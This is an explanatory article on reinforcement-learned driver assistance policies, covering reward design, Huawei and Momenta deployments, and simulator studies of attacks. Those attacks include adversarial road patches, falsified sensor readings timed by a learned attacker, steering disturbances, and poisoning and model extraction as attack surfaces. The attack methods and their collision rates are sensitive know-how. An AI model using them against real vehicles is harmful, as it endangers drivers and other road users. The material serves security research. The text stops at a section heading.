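# Deep reinforcement learning in driver assistance systems: attack surfaces, reverse engineering and assurance

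## Driver assistance, reinforcement learning and attackers

A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates a car while the human driver supervises. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a set distance to the car ahead. Newer systems also hold the lane, change lanes and cross city junctions. For years engineers wrote most of the decision rules by hand. Many now train a neural network to choose the car's path, and some suppliers do this with deep reinforcement learning. They let the network act, score the outcome, and adjust the network so that it scores higher next time. Huawei and Momenta have systems trained this way in cars on sale.

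Reinforcement learning arguably exposes a car to attacks that earlier designs did not face, because it adds parts that someone could tamper with, such as a reward function and a simulator. It may also produce habits towards other traffic that a hostile driver could exploit. There is a decent case, however, that the training method makes no difference, since a doctored road sign spoils the camera image however the engineers trained the software behind the camera.

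### Who is driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual scale, which sorts systems into six levels by how the machine and the human divide the driving. The examples below follow PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from an American public education campaign.

| Level | The system, while engaged | The human | Example |
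|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches for hazards, takes over at once when needed | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Need not supervise, but takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
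| 4 | Drives under set conditions and handles its own failures | Rides | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a human could | Rides | A driverless taxi without area limits |

Driver assistance means Levels 1 and 2, while systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems. The distinction matters for security because an attack on a supervised car has to get past the driver as well as the software. How much protection this gives depends on whether the driver is actually watching the road. SAE International assigns roles by design, so a driver who has stopped watching still counts as the driver and is still supposed to be watching. The levels are technical categories and do not determine legal liability.

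A Level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of the objects and events on a road. SAE International does not count a miss caused by a design limit as a system failure, and the driver is responsible for catching it. An attack that causes such a miss may therefore look like ordinary system behaviour.

### From camera to steering wheel

In a modular design, information passes through three stages, which Demontis, Pintor and colleagues call perception, planning and control in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021). Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a description of the scene, such as a lorry 60 metres ahead in the same lane. Planning picks a manoeuvre, and control calculates the steering angle and brake pressure needed to carry it out.

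An end-to-end model replaces the first two stages with a single network. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as taking in camera images, navigation commands and the car's own motion, and producing a path for the next few seconds. Engineers can optimise everything together and need fewer hand-built interfaces, but there may be no explicit list of objects for a separate program to check before the car acts.

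End-to-end design and reinforcement learning are independent choices. Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train only the planner of a modular system, and they can train an end-to-end model purely on recorded human driving. A weakness in an end-to-end model is therefore not necessarily a weakness of reinforcement learning.

Other software usually processes a network's output before the car acts on it. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much this software matters. They tested three open-source driving programs from a public competition in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, by placing patterned patches in the virtual scene. They computed the patterns with full knowledge of each program's network. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. Patches designed to steer it off course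 changed the path the network predicted, but two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, still drove correctly. TCP has a rule that overrides the network when the predicted path points too far from the next GPS waypoint, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers switched that rule off. The attack on NEAT failed even then, probably because of the controller that converts the path into steering.

The trial was small, covering two locations in one simulated town, and as far as Wong and colleagues know, no real vehicle runs any of these programs. They also assumed that nobody was in the driver's seat, so the patches did not have to be inconspicuous. Still, the trial is good evidence that fooling a network does not necessarily change how the car moves, and that braking may be easier to provoke than steering.

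### Learning from reward and learning from people

For a car following another on a motorway, the *observation* is what its sensors report at one moment: the distance to the car ahead, the two speeds and its position in the lane. The *action* is what the car does next, such as braking gently or holding its speed. The *reward* is a number that grades the result, perhaps slightly positive for progress, negative for harsh braking and strongly negative for a collision. The *policy* is the function that turns each observation into an action or a planned path; in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Demontis and colleagues point out that the observation may differ from the true state of the road, and much of the later discussion of attackers concerns that difference.

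Training aims at the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, closing up on the car in front adds one point per step for ten steps, and a collision on the eleventh step subtracts 100. After discounting, the ten points are worth about 6.5 and the collision about −35, so training pushes the policy to keep its distance. But if the collision happens only one time in ten, its expected value is about −3.5, and training pushes the policy to tailgate.

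Real rewards are more elaborate than this. Yang and colleagues describe scores that combine collisions, time to collision, staying on the drivable surface, comfort and progress. They add that researchers usually tune the weights by hand, and that a policy can raise its combined score by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall. This can happen without an attacker, though an attacker could take advantage of the result.

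Imitation learning does not use a reward. Engineers collect pairs of observations and human actions, and adjust the network until its output matches the human's as closely as possible. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, describes behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, as the dominant way to train driving policies. The recordings contain only situations that competent humans get into, so a policy that drifts slightly off centre receives an observation a little unlike anything in them. It then responds a little worse, drifts further, and may end up off the road.

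*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. There are T occasions for a first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and a first mistake can spoil up to T later steps. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the expected number of mistakes in that minute would be 0.06 if errors stayed isolated, but the compounding bound is 36.

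That is a worst case, and Ross and colleagues also offered a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and the engineers retrain it on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from any single error with few further mistakes. This condition matters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert as it goes. Motorway driving involves both recoverable and unrecoverable errors, since a car can recover from a 20-centimetre drift but not from hitting the crash barrier.

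Reinforcement learning addresses the same problem by training the policy on situations that its own actions produce, so training includes the consequences of its errors. This might make the policy steadier than one trained by imitation when an attacker pushes it off course. However, the benefit extends only to situations that training covered, and an attacker can look for ones it missed. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning cannot improve behaviour that the policy never tries, and that the policy learns little from routine scenes, where every option scores about the same.

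In current research, engineers mostly train a policy by imitation first and then refine it by reward, a stage that Yang and colleagues class as post-training. They often add a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The refined policy inherits a good deal from imitation, presumably including some of its sensitivity to doctored images. *DriveZero* (2026) separates the methods further. One policy learns by reward in simplified worlds built from driving logs, and a camera-based network, which never trains on a reward itself, then learns to reproduce that policy's paths. "Trained with reinforcement learning" can therefore describe quite different software, and a camera attack and a hostile driver may be probing different parts of it.

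In an open-loop test, researchers feed the policy recorded scenes and compare its planned path with the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next. Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence because open-loop tests don't measure how errors accumulate or whether the policy recovers from them. Attack results need the same caution, since altering the plan on one recorded frame does not show whether the car would have corrected itself half a second later.

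### Accident and attack

Low sun that washes out a lane marking creates a safety problem, while a person who repaints the marking to send cars into the next lane creates a security problem, though the car may make the same wrong move in both cases. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) makes the same distinction. It treats rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, and it classes a model's gradual loss of accuracy, as real-world data diverges from its training data, as non-adversarial.

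Safety engineers can argue that a system may be acceptable if a failure occurs once in a hundred million kilometres. That frequency means little once an attacker can reproduce the failure at a chosen place and time. Vehicle cybersecurity law and safety standards therefore call for different kinds of evidence from carmakers.

### What attackers want, and what they have

An attacker's most serious goal is to cause a crash. This is difficult because the false manoeuvre has to come at a bad moment and take effect before the driver can react. Nuisance braking is easier to cause. A car that brakes for no reason endangers the traffic behind it, and if it does so often enough, its owner will switch the system off.

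A thief wants the model itself, which may be the product of years of data collection and training. Stealing it need not affect the car, but the thief can use a copy to rehearse other attacks. Finally, an owner may want to unlock a feature that the carmaker charges extra for. The owner would then attack the licence check around the software, and how the policy was trained does not matter.

As for means, Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical, remote and privileged access, and they do not assume that one attacker has all of them. In practice the range runs roughly as follows:

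- Paint, stickers or a printed sign, which anyone can place on a road that the target will use.
- A second car, whose driver can cut in, brake or hover alongside.
- A purchased vehicle, which the attacker can study and take apart at leisure.
- Access to the training data, through a supplier, an employee or a public dataset.
- Access to the channel through which the carmaker sends software updates.

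What an attacker knows matters as much as what they can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, or weights, while in a black-box attack they do not. Demontis and colleagues consider it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge, but useful to designers as a worst case. In a transfer attack, an attacker without full knowledge builds a substitute model, develops an attack against it, and tries that attack on the real target. The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is less clear when the attacker can buy the vehicle, because a network that runs on board has its weights stored somewhere in the car.

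### Points of attack, from training data to steering command

1. Recorded driving data. Someone who can add, delete or relabel examples can degrade the policy generally, or plant a backdoor: behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
2. The reward, the simulator and the training code. A corrupted score teaches the wrong lesson even when the driving data are clean. Some researchers derive feedback from logs of moments when a human took over, which makes those logs worth protecting too.
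3. The stored weights and the update channel. A tampered update can replace the policy outright, and a leak gives it away.
4. The road scene. Paint, stickers and objects can carry an adversarial perturbation, a change chosen to make the model err.
5. Other road users. A hostile driver changes the situation itself, so the sensors may report it accurately and the policy may still respond badly.
6. The sensors. Light or radio signals can produce readings of things that are not there.
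7. The link between sensors and model. Here an intruder alters the observation after an honest measurement.
8. The running model. Its inputs and outputs may be enough for model extraction, which means building a working copy. Timing, power use and electromagnetic leakage can reveal more.
9. The rules, the controller and the in-car network that carries the steering command. Interference at this stage bypasses the policy.

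An error that enters at an early stage makes the car move wrongly only if it persists through every later stage. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", 2025) surveys sensor attacks on cars, drones and ground robots and traces the conditions under which such errors persist.

Most of the list would apply to any learned driving system, and Demontis and colleagues found that the attacks researchers had tried on reinforcement learning were a subset of those already devised for other machine learning. The reward and the simulator are the most likely sources of new weaknesses, perhaps along with the policy's responses to other road users. To show that reward training causes a weakness, an experimenter would have to attack two policies with the same sensors, network design and surrounding rules, one trained by imitation and the other by reward. Attacking only the reward-trained policy can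 reveal a failure but can't show that the training caused it.

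## Huawei and Momenta: reinforcement learning in cars on sale

*World Engine* (2026) compares the safety of two driving policies from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and comes close to the comparison just described. The policies share sensors and network design, but engineers trained one by imitation alone and refined the other with reinforcement learning. The paper describes the training in unusual detail but does not test attacks on either policy.

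Huawei ADS (Advanced Driving System) is a driver assistance system that runs on more than a million vehicles and covers whole journeys through cities and on motorways. Recorded driving contains very few near-collisions, and nobody can safely stage thousands of them in real traffic, so the researchers create them in a simulator, starting from recorded scenes.

### From recorded driving to reward

The researchers first train an end-to-end model by imitation. In the public version, which they built on the open driving dataset nuPlan, the model scores a fixed list of candidate paths and picks the best one.

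They then look for scenes in which this model fails. They take the path it plans in each recorded scene and play it out in a simple simulator, where vehicles are boxes on a map and the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. If the car hits something or leaves the road, the scene goes on a list. On nuPlan the list came to 5,340 scenes out of roughly 50,000. Huawei's model, which had learned from far more data, failed in a substantially smaller proportion. (Such a list would interest an attacker too, since it catalogues situations in which the model crashes.)

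3D Gaussian splatting uses the recorded images to rebuild each scene on the list as a virtual cloud of soft coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from any camera position. The model can therefore brake or swerve where the original driver did not, and still receive camera images that match its new path. Vehicles and pedestrians are separate from the background, so the researchers can move or remove them.

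A second model generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic. One setting keeps the original encounter and shifts everyone's destination slightly. Another, called "intent attack", picks a nearby road user at random and gives it a destination close to where the car in training is heading, so the two are likely to get in each other's way. The training therefore already includes a crude hostile driver. A real hostile driver could be more inventive, because the software steers its traffic towards realistic driving and discards scenes that fail its plausibility checks.

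Finally, the policy drives in these worlds and learns from rewards. The software focuses training on moments of failure or near-failure, and mixes in ordinary recorded driving so that the policy can still handle a quiet road.

### What the reward pays for

For the nuPlan version, the researchers published the reward in full:

r = collision × road × (5 · progress + 5 · margin + 2 · comfort) / 12

Every term lies between 0 and 1.

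- *Collision* is 0 if the car is at fault in hitting another road user, 0.5 for a single collision with a stationary object, and 1 otherwise.
- *Road* is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
- *Progress* is the distance covered, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover.
- *Margin* is 1 if, at present speeds, the car is more than one second away from hitting anyone around it, and 0 otherwise.
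- *Comfort* is 1 if acceleration and steering stay within limits based on human driving, and 0 otherwise.

The collision and road terms multiply everything else, so smooth driving cannot make up for a crash. A car that comfortably covers 60% of the possible distance with a safe margin scores (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83. A car that stands still on an empty road scores 0.58, as does one that makes full progress with a safety margin of less than a second. The researchers found that giving progress and margin equal weight helped avoid policies that stop permanently or rush through near misses.

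The words "at fault" matter for security. In the closely related score that the researchers use for testing, the car is at fault when it hits a stationary object, when it runs into someone with its front, and in some side collisions, but not when it is hit from behind. A policy that brakes hard for no reason and causes a rear-end collision would presumably lose points for comfort and progress, and perhaps for margin, but it would not score zero as it would for a frontal collision. Wong and colleagues also found needless braking easier to provoke with their patches. Training with a reward of this form may therefore do little to make a policy resist that kind of attack. According to the researchers, Huawei's version keeps the same learning objectives but involves additional engineering, so it may treat rear-end collisions differently.

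### The pull of the imitation policy

The reward is only part of what the training optimises. The full objective is:

maximise E[ R(τ) − λ Σₜ KL( π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ) ) ]

τ is one drive, recorded or simulated, and E means the average over many drives. R(τ) is the drive's total discounted reward. π is the policy in training, π_ref is the imitation policy it started from, and oₜ is the observation at step t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. It is zero when they agree and grows when the new policy often chooses something that the imitation policy rarely chose. λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

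A single decision shows how this works. Suppose the imitation policy brakes 10% of the time, braking earns 1, and not braking earns 0. The best new policy gives each action *a* a probability proportional to:

π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)

With λ = 0.5, braking gets a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, and not braking gets 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9. The new policy therefore brakes 0.74/1.64 of the time, or about 45%. With λ = 0.25, the weight for braking rises to 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and the policy brakes 86% of the time.

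At λ = 0.5, the policy brakes only 45% of the time, even though braking is plainly better, because of the penalty. Braking 45% of the time scores about 0.25, while leaving the imitation policy unchanged would score 0.10. Always braking would earn 1 but incur a penalty of about 1.15, for a net score of −0.15.

The starting point matters a great deal. If the imitation policy brakes only one time in a thousand, the same reward with λ = 0.25 raises braking to just 5%. If it never brakes, the new policy never brakes either, however large the reward. So the penalty protects ordinary driving skills, but it also tends to preserve blind spots. (The formula is exact only if training can set every probability freely. In a neural network, a correction in one scene spills over into others, for better or worse.)

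### What changed after reward training

The nuPlan tests used 288 difficult four-second scenes, all in simulation. A run succeeded if the car completed the scene without colliding or leaving the road. The progress score compared the distance the car covered with the distance a human driver covered.

| Training after the initial imitation | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
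| Imitation, recorded difficult scenes | 74.5% | 47.6 |
| Reward, recorded ordinary scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Reward, recorded difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Reward, replays of synthetic difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Reward, interactive difficult scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Reward, interactive difficult scenes with generated traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Reward training on recorded scenes did not raise the success rate. The rate rose when the researchers added simulated scenes, in which no human had driven. The comparison includes no policy trained by imitation in those same scenes, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the reward and how much from the new situations.

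The synthetic replays produced a policy that crashed much less but made about 30% less progress than the original, so it probably avoided crashes in many scenes by hanging back. On crashes alone, it would have rated almost as highly as the full method. A car driven by such a policy is presumably also easier to bring to a halt on purpose.

The full method still has clear commercial appeal, because the researchers estimate by extrapolation that matching its gain with recorded data alone would take roughly ten times as much data.

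For Huawei ADS, the team trained the imitation policy on about 80,000 hours of driving from test fleets and customers' cars in more than 100 cities. Post-training used 1 million generated clips and 5 million ordinary ones. The team then ran both policies on the car's own computer, feeding it simulated sensor data in scenarios of about 20 seconds each.

| Test set | Scenarios | Event | Reduction after post-training |
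|---|---|---|---|
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at junctions | 24.1% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Cut-in collisions | 45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | 13.4% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving road users | 13.2% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | Collisions with stationary objects | 20.0% |

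All six figures show an improvement, in ordinary driving as well as in the rare cases. The reliability of each figure depends on how many collisions it is based on, since a fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both reductions of 45.5%. The largest gain was in cut-ins, which the generated traffic can produce on demand. This is consistent with the idea that reward training helps most in situations the policy has been trained on. The post-trained policy might therefore cope better with a hostile driver who cuts in abruptly, at least if the manoeuvre resembles those used in training.

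### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

The team also tested both policies on public roads in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The post-trained policy covered about 200 km without an intervention by the safety driver. The imitation policy needed one intervention, when it failed to respond to a car merging from the next lane and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the post-trained policy adjusted its speed early and passed without trouble.

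This is a good illustration but very weak statistical evidence. A policy that needed help once every 100 km on average would still have about a 13% chance of finishing 200 km without any. If two equally good policies cover the same distance and need one intervention between them, either is equally likely to be the one that needs it. To show with 95% confidence that a policy needs help no more than once in 10,000 km, a team would have to drive about 30,000 km without an intervention.

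The test vehicle was an AITO M9 in development mode, in which the model's output passed through a lightweight control module straight to the chassis. This setup is useful for judging the policy by itself, but much less useful for judging a customer's car, where there may be other software between the policy and the brakes.

The test also isn't evidence that this policy shipped. The researchers describe a platform for releasing post-trained policies gradually and withdrawing them if performance drops, but they don't identify a release that customers received. *World Engine* establishes that engineers have applied reward training within the development system of a product on sale, but not whether the million cars already on the road run a policy trained this way.

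The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the method, several of which are relevant to security. The search for failures can only find kinds of trouble that someone has already recorded, so it would miss a new trick by a hostile driver. The simulated images degrade when the car strays far from the recorded path, and the resulting artefacts may affect what the policy learns. Pedestrians and cyclists are the least realistic part of the generated traffic. The rewards are hand-written and may miss things that human drivers care about.

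Several rounds of post-training also tended to make the policy unstable in the small nuPlan model, which has 58 million parameters. The researchers don't know whether larger models would be more stable. This could matter to a carmaker that finds an exploitable behaviour in its policy, because the obvious fix is another round of training on the situation that triggers it, which might disrupt behaviour that was previously sound.

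### Momenta's R6 and R7

Momenta is a Chinese company that sells driver assistance software to carmakers, including the Chinese joint ventures of General Motors and Toyota. Its public claims about reinforcement learning come mostly from announcements and press releases, which are weaker evidence than a documented experiment.

Momenta announced its R6 model in April 2025. China Daily's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025) reported that R6 would explore new driving behaviour in simulation and learn from the experience, whereas Momenta's earlier products had used imitation learning. That August, Momenta (2025) said R6 would debut in the Buick Electra L7, where it would handle parking and city driving, including roundabouts, toll stations and detours around stopped vehicles. Momenta called R6 the first system in China to reach "true mass production" with reinforcement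 learning in an end-to-end design.

In March 2026, when it received a supplier award from FAW Toyota, Momenta (2026) said that R6 would go into the Toyota bZ5 and other models that year. It described the training as "reward-driven" and based on more than 100 million samples selected from over 8 billion kilometres of driving. Neither announcement explains what the reward measures (r in the objective above) or how strongly the training holds the policy to its imitation starting point (λ).

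Momenta (2026) presented the successor, R7, at the Beijing motor show in April. The company calls it a world model, meaning a network that predicts how a scene will develop, including how it will respond to the car's own actions. The network first learns from recorded driving, then serves as a simulator in which the driving system practises by reinforcement learning. Momenta puts the number of simulated runs in the tens of millions. If this description is accurate, errors in the recorded data could distort both what the system first learns and the simulator in which it later practises.

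It is not entirely clear when R7 reached customers. Momenta said in April that it had entered mass production, but in July Cadillac announced that it would be the first to mass-produce a car with R7, according to IT之家's *凯迪拉克官宣将行业首发量产 Momenta R7 世界模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Perhaps the April claim referred to an earlier step, such as finishing the software for production. By September R7 was in several production models, as 财闻's *营收同比增长75.9%，Momenta R7世界模型落地多款量产车型* (2026) reported alongside Momenta's half-year results. In late October Momenta said that a larger version, R7 Ultra, was coming soon, with five times as many parameters and a fivefold improvement in safety performance, according to 东方财富网's *Momenta即将发布R7 Ultra世界模型，安全性能表现提升5倍* (2026). So far, the only source for that claim is Momenta itself.

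Momenta also reported in April 2026 that more than 800,000 vehicles carried its systems. That total covers Momenta systems of all kinds, not just those with a reward-trained policy. Nearly 300,000 of the vehicles were already on the road a year earlier, before R6 launched. Some of them may have received newer software since then, but it is impossible to tell how many from the company's total.

### Tesla and NVIDIA

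Tesla has described the training of FSD (Supervised), its Level 2 system, in two ways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The April 2026 release notes, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of training. Another copy of the notes, in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, mentions added rewards for safer behaviour around small animals. The descriptions of imitation and reinforcement learning are compatible if Tesla trains by imitation first and by reward afterwards. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers developers a family of driving models called Alpamayo. Its *Model Development for Robotaxis and Autonomous Vehicles* describes refining such models through reinforcement learning, but does not establish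 what any particular car on sale contains.

### What remains unknown

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the shipped policy's behaviour comes from reward in any of these products. Even for Huawei's test policy, the available figures are indirect. Generated clips made up one sixth of the post-training data, and post-training took about 27% of the total computing time. Neither figure measures the effect on behaviour, since brief training could greatly change how a car handles cut-ins and leave almost everything else the same. The informative test would be to run a shipped policy and its imitation-only predecessor through the same scenes, but only the company has both.

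The checks around each policy are equally hard to see from outside, but they can determine whether an attack succeeds, as in the trial by Wong and colleagues. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, has published fixed safety rules for use around a learned policy, and the code of openpilot, a driver assistance system, is open source. Momenta promises safety assurance across the "full-chain, full-process" of intelligent driving but does not describe the mechanisms.

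Anything an outsider learns may also go out of date quickly. Momenta says the Electra L7's capabilities evolve continuously through over-the-air updates, so two researchers who test the same model of car a few months apart may be testing different policies, with different checks around them.

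## False sensor readings and altered steering in simulators

Researchers who study attacks on reinforcement-learned driving policies usually train a small policy in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and every number the policy receives can be altered. Some experiments falsify the policy's observations, while others change only the steering command before it reaches the wheels. Both kinds of attack can cause crashes in most runs, but it is much less clear that reinforcement learning is the reason.

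### How a false reading becomes a wrong action

The attacker adds a change δ to an honest observation s, so that the policy π receives s + δ. To keep the change hard to notice, δ may not alter any single input by more than a limit ε. The attacker then looks for the most harmful change within that limit:

choose δ to maximise harm( π(s + δ) ), with |δ| ≤ ε

A simple car-following rule shows what this does to a car:

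acceleration = 0.2 × (gap − desired gap) + 0.6 × relative speed

The gap is in metres, and relative speed is the speed of the car in front minus that of the following car, in metres per second. Suppose both cars travel at the same speed and the gap equals the desired one, so the rule commands no acceleration. If an attacker then overstates the gap by 5 m, the rule commands 0.2 × 5 = 1 m/s², and the following car starts to close in. The reported gap then shrinks and the relative speed turns negative, which both reduce the acceleration. The following car settles where the *reported* gap equals the desired one, so the true gap is 5 m too short. This takes about ten seconds if the car in front holds its speed.

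If the false reading lasts only one second, the car is about 1 m too close about three seconds after the attack begins, then drifts back to the correct distance. Nobody would notice this error on an open motorway, but it causes a crash if the car is crossing a junction with half a metre to spare.

An attacker can also use the numbers 0.2 and 0.6 to choose which readings to falsify. A neural network has no such fixed numbers, but in any given situation its output is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate these sensitivities, or gradients, directly. One who doesn't can estimate them by making small changes to the inputs and watching the output. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, by Zhang, Azad and colleagues, applies this estimation method to two simulated lane-changing policies.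 Altering sensor values by up to 10% cut the policies' reward by 60% or more. The experiments made the generous assumption that the attacker was already inside the car's systems and could falsify every sensor indefinitely.

A lower reward does not necessarily mean a crash. Most reward functions for driving favour speed, so an attacker who only minimises the reward may make the car drive slowly and safely.

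### Choosing the moment

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, dealt with both problems, the timing and the goal, by training the attacker with reinforcement learning too. The attacker earns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by slowing the car down. It also has a limited number of attacks per drive:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ · collisionₜ ], with s′ₜ = sₜ + xₜδₜ, |δₜ| ≤ ε and Σₜ xₜ ≤ Γ

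At each step t, xₜ is 1 if the attacker tampers with the observation and 0 otherwise. Γ is the maximum number of attacks, and γ is the discount factor, as before. The attacker receives the car's observation, the action the car is about to take, and the number of attacks remaining. It decides whether to attack now and which acceleration to aim for. A separate calculation finds a δ that pushes the policy towards that acceleration. Because each attack leaves one fewer for later, the attacker learns during training to wait for moments when a small error is hard to undo.

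The experiment used SUMO, a traffic simulator, and a single manoeuvre: a left turn across traffic at a junction without lights. The driving policy received its own speed and direction, plus the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles, roughly 26 numbers in all. It controlled only acceleration and braking. The researchers trained four such policies, three with standard reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and one with FNI-RL, an algorithm designed for safer driving. They compared the attacker with two simpler ones that tampered at every step, one aiming for random actions and the other for harmful ones. These are the collision rates over 100 test drives, with the average number of attacks per drive in brackets:

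| Driving policy | No attack | Random, every step | Harmful, every step | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

So two or three well-timed false readings did nearly as much damage as about twenty. They also did nearly as much as direct control of the accelerator, which produced a collision rate of 94% to 100%. The safety-oriented policy was no harder to crash than the others. In lighter traffic, the rates fell to between 64% and 84%.

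Fan and colleagues report a collision rate of over 90% within three attacks in most cases, but three is an average, and the attacker could use more in any one drive. When the researchers capped the number of attacks per drive at three or four, the collision rate was still above 70% in most cases.

They also describe the attack as black-box, which is harder to accept because the two methods they use to calculate δ, FGSM and PGD, need the policy's gradients, and an outsider would not have those. The results are best read as showing what an attacker could do with the policy's weights, or perhaps with a very good copy of the policy.

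### Learning from earlier attacks

A tight limit on attacks makes the attacker harder to train, because most of its early attempts fail and give it nothing to learn from. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, June 2025) addresses this by training an expert to imitate successful attacks from earlier experiments, then penalizing the new attacker for deviating from that expert. The penalty is the same KL divergence that Huawei uses to keep its driving policy close to an imitation policy, but here its weight shrinks as the attacker improves, so the attacker can outperform a mediocre expert.

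The tests again used SUMO and similar inputs, with a motorway merge as well as the left turn. Calculating δ again required access to the driving policy. This time the attacker could attack at most four times per drive, and the researchers trained each attacker five times from different random starting points. Without an attack, the driving policies crashed in at most 2% of drives. The expert-guided attacker caused collisions in 56% to 83% of drives.

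The benefit of the guidance itself is less certain. The new method beat a plain learned attacker in four of six combinations of policy and manoeuvre, though in one of them by less than a percentage point. It tied in one and did worse in the other, where the collision rate dropped from 66% to 56%. The biggest gain was against the TD3 policy in the left turn, where the collision rate rose from 39% to about 80%. Two simpler ways of using the same expert reached 78% and 80% in that case, so most of the benefit apparently came from having the expert's examples rather than from how the new method used them. This is a concern for defenders because it suggests that attackers can reuse what they learn on one policy against another.

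### Disturbing the steering

Falsifying observations requires access to data inside the car. In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues considered an attacker without this access who can add a limited disturbance to the steering signal. The attacker watches the road through a separate roof camera or relies on a hidden motion sensor, and knows nothing about the driving software's internals. It does need to practise, so the researchers let it train offline against an identical copy of the software.

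This kind of attack bypasses the policy, but the policy can still fight back, because it observes the car drifting and can steer the other way. In the version that Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, describe in more detail, the steering command at each tenth of a second is:

new command = 0.1 × (policy's adjustment + disturbance) + 0.9 × previous command

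A single disturbance therefore shifts the steering by only a tenth of its own size. If it continues for a second and the policy does nothing, the shift grows to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the disturbance's size. The policy's adjustment can be as large as the strongest disturbance in most of the tests, so in principle it could cancel the attack completely if it responded quickly and accurately enough. The car could also slow down, because the attacker does not interfere with the brakes.

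The 2023 experiment took place in CARLA, on a motorway where the car had to overtake six slower vehicles. The researchers trained the attacker to push the car sideways once it was alongside another vehicle. They tested the attack on both CARLA's built-in modular software, which plans a path and follows it with a conventional feedback controller, and an end-to-end policy they had trained by reinforcement learning to steer from simulated camera images.

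The modular driver was more resistant to attack than the reinforcement-learned one. Attacks mostly succeeded once the average disturbance exceeded about 0.6 for the modular driver and about 0.5 for the learned one, on a scale where 1 is the largest adjustment the driver itself can make. Successful attacks took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular driver and 0.87 seconds against the learned one. Wu and colleagues compare this with 1.25 seconds for the fastest human reactions in complex traffic, so a supervising human would probably react too late in either case. The attacker using the hidden motion sensor did nearly as well as the one using the camera, once the researchers had trained it to imitate the camera-based attacker.

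They credit the modular driver's feedback controller, which corrects any departure from the path at once. The learned driver was rewarded for speed and safety as well as path-following, and it may have given up some precision to go faster.

In the 2025 study, the modular driver again coped well with small disturbances, but it became highly vulnerable to large ones, which the end-to-end policy handled better. Wu and colleagues also tested a third driver, trained by reinforcement learning in the same way as the end-to-end policy but given eight numbers instead of images, including the path errors that a conventional controller uses. Much like the modular driver, it stayed stable under small disturbances and deteriorated sharply above a certain level. The two policies with the same kind of training thus had different weaknesses, apparently because their inputs differed.

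### Training against an attacker

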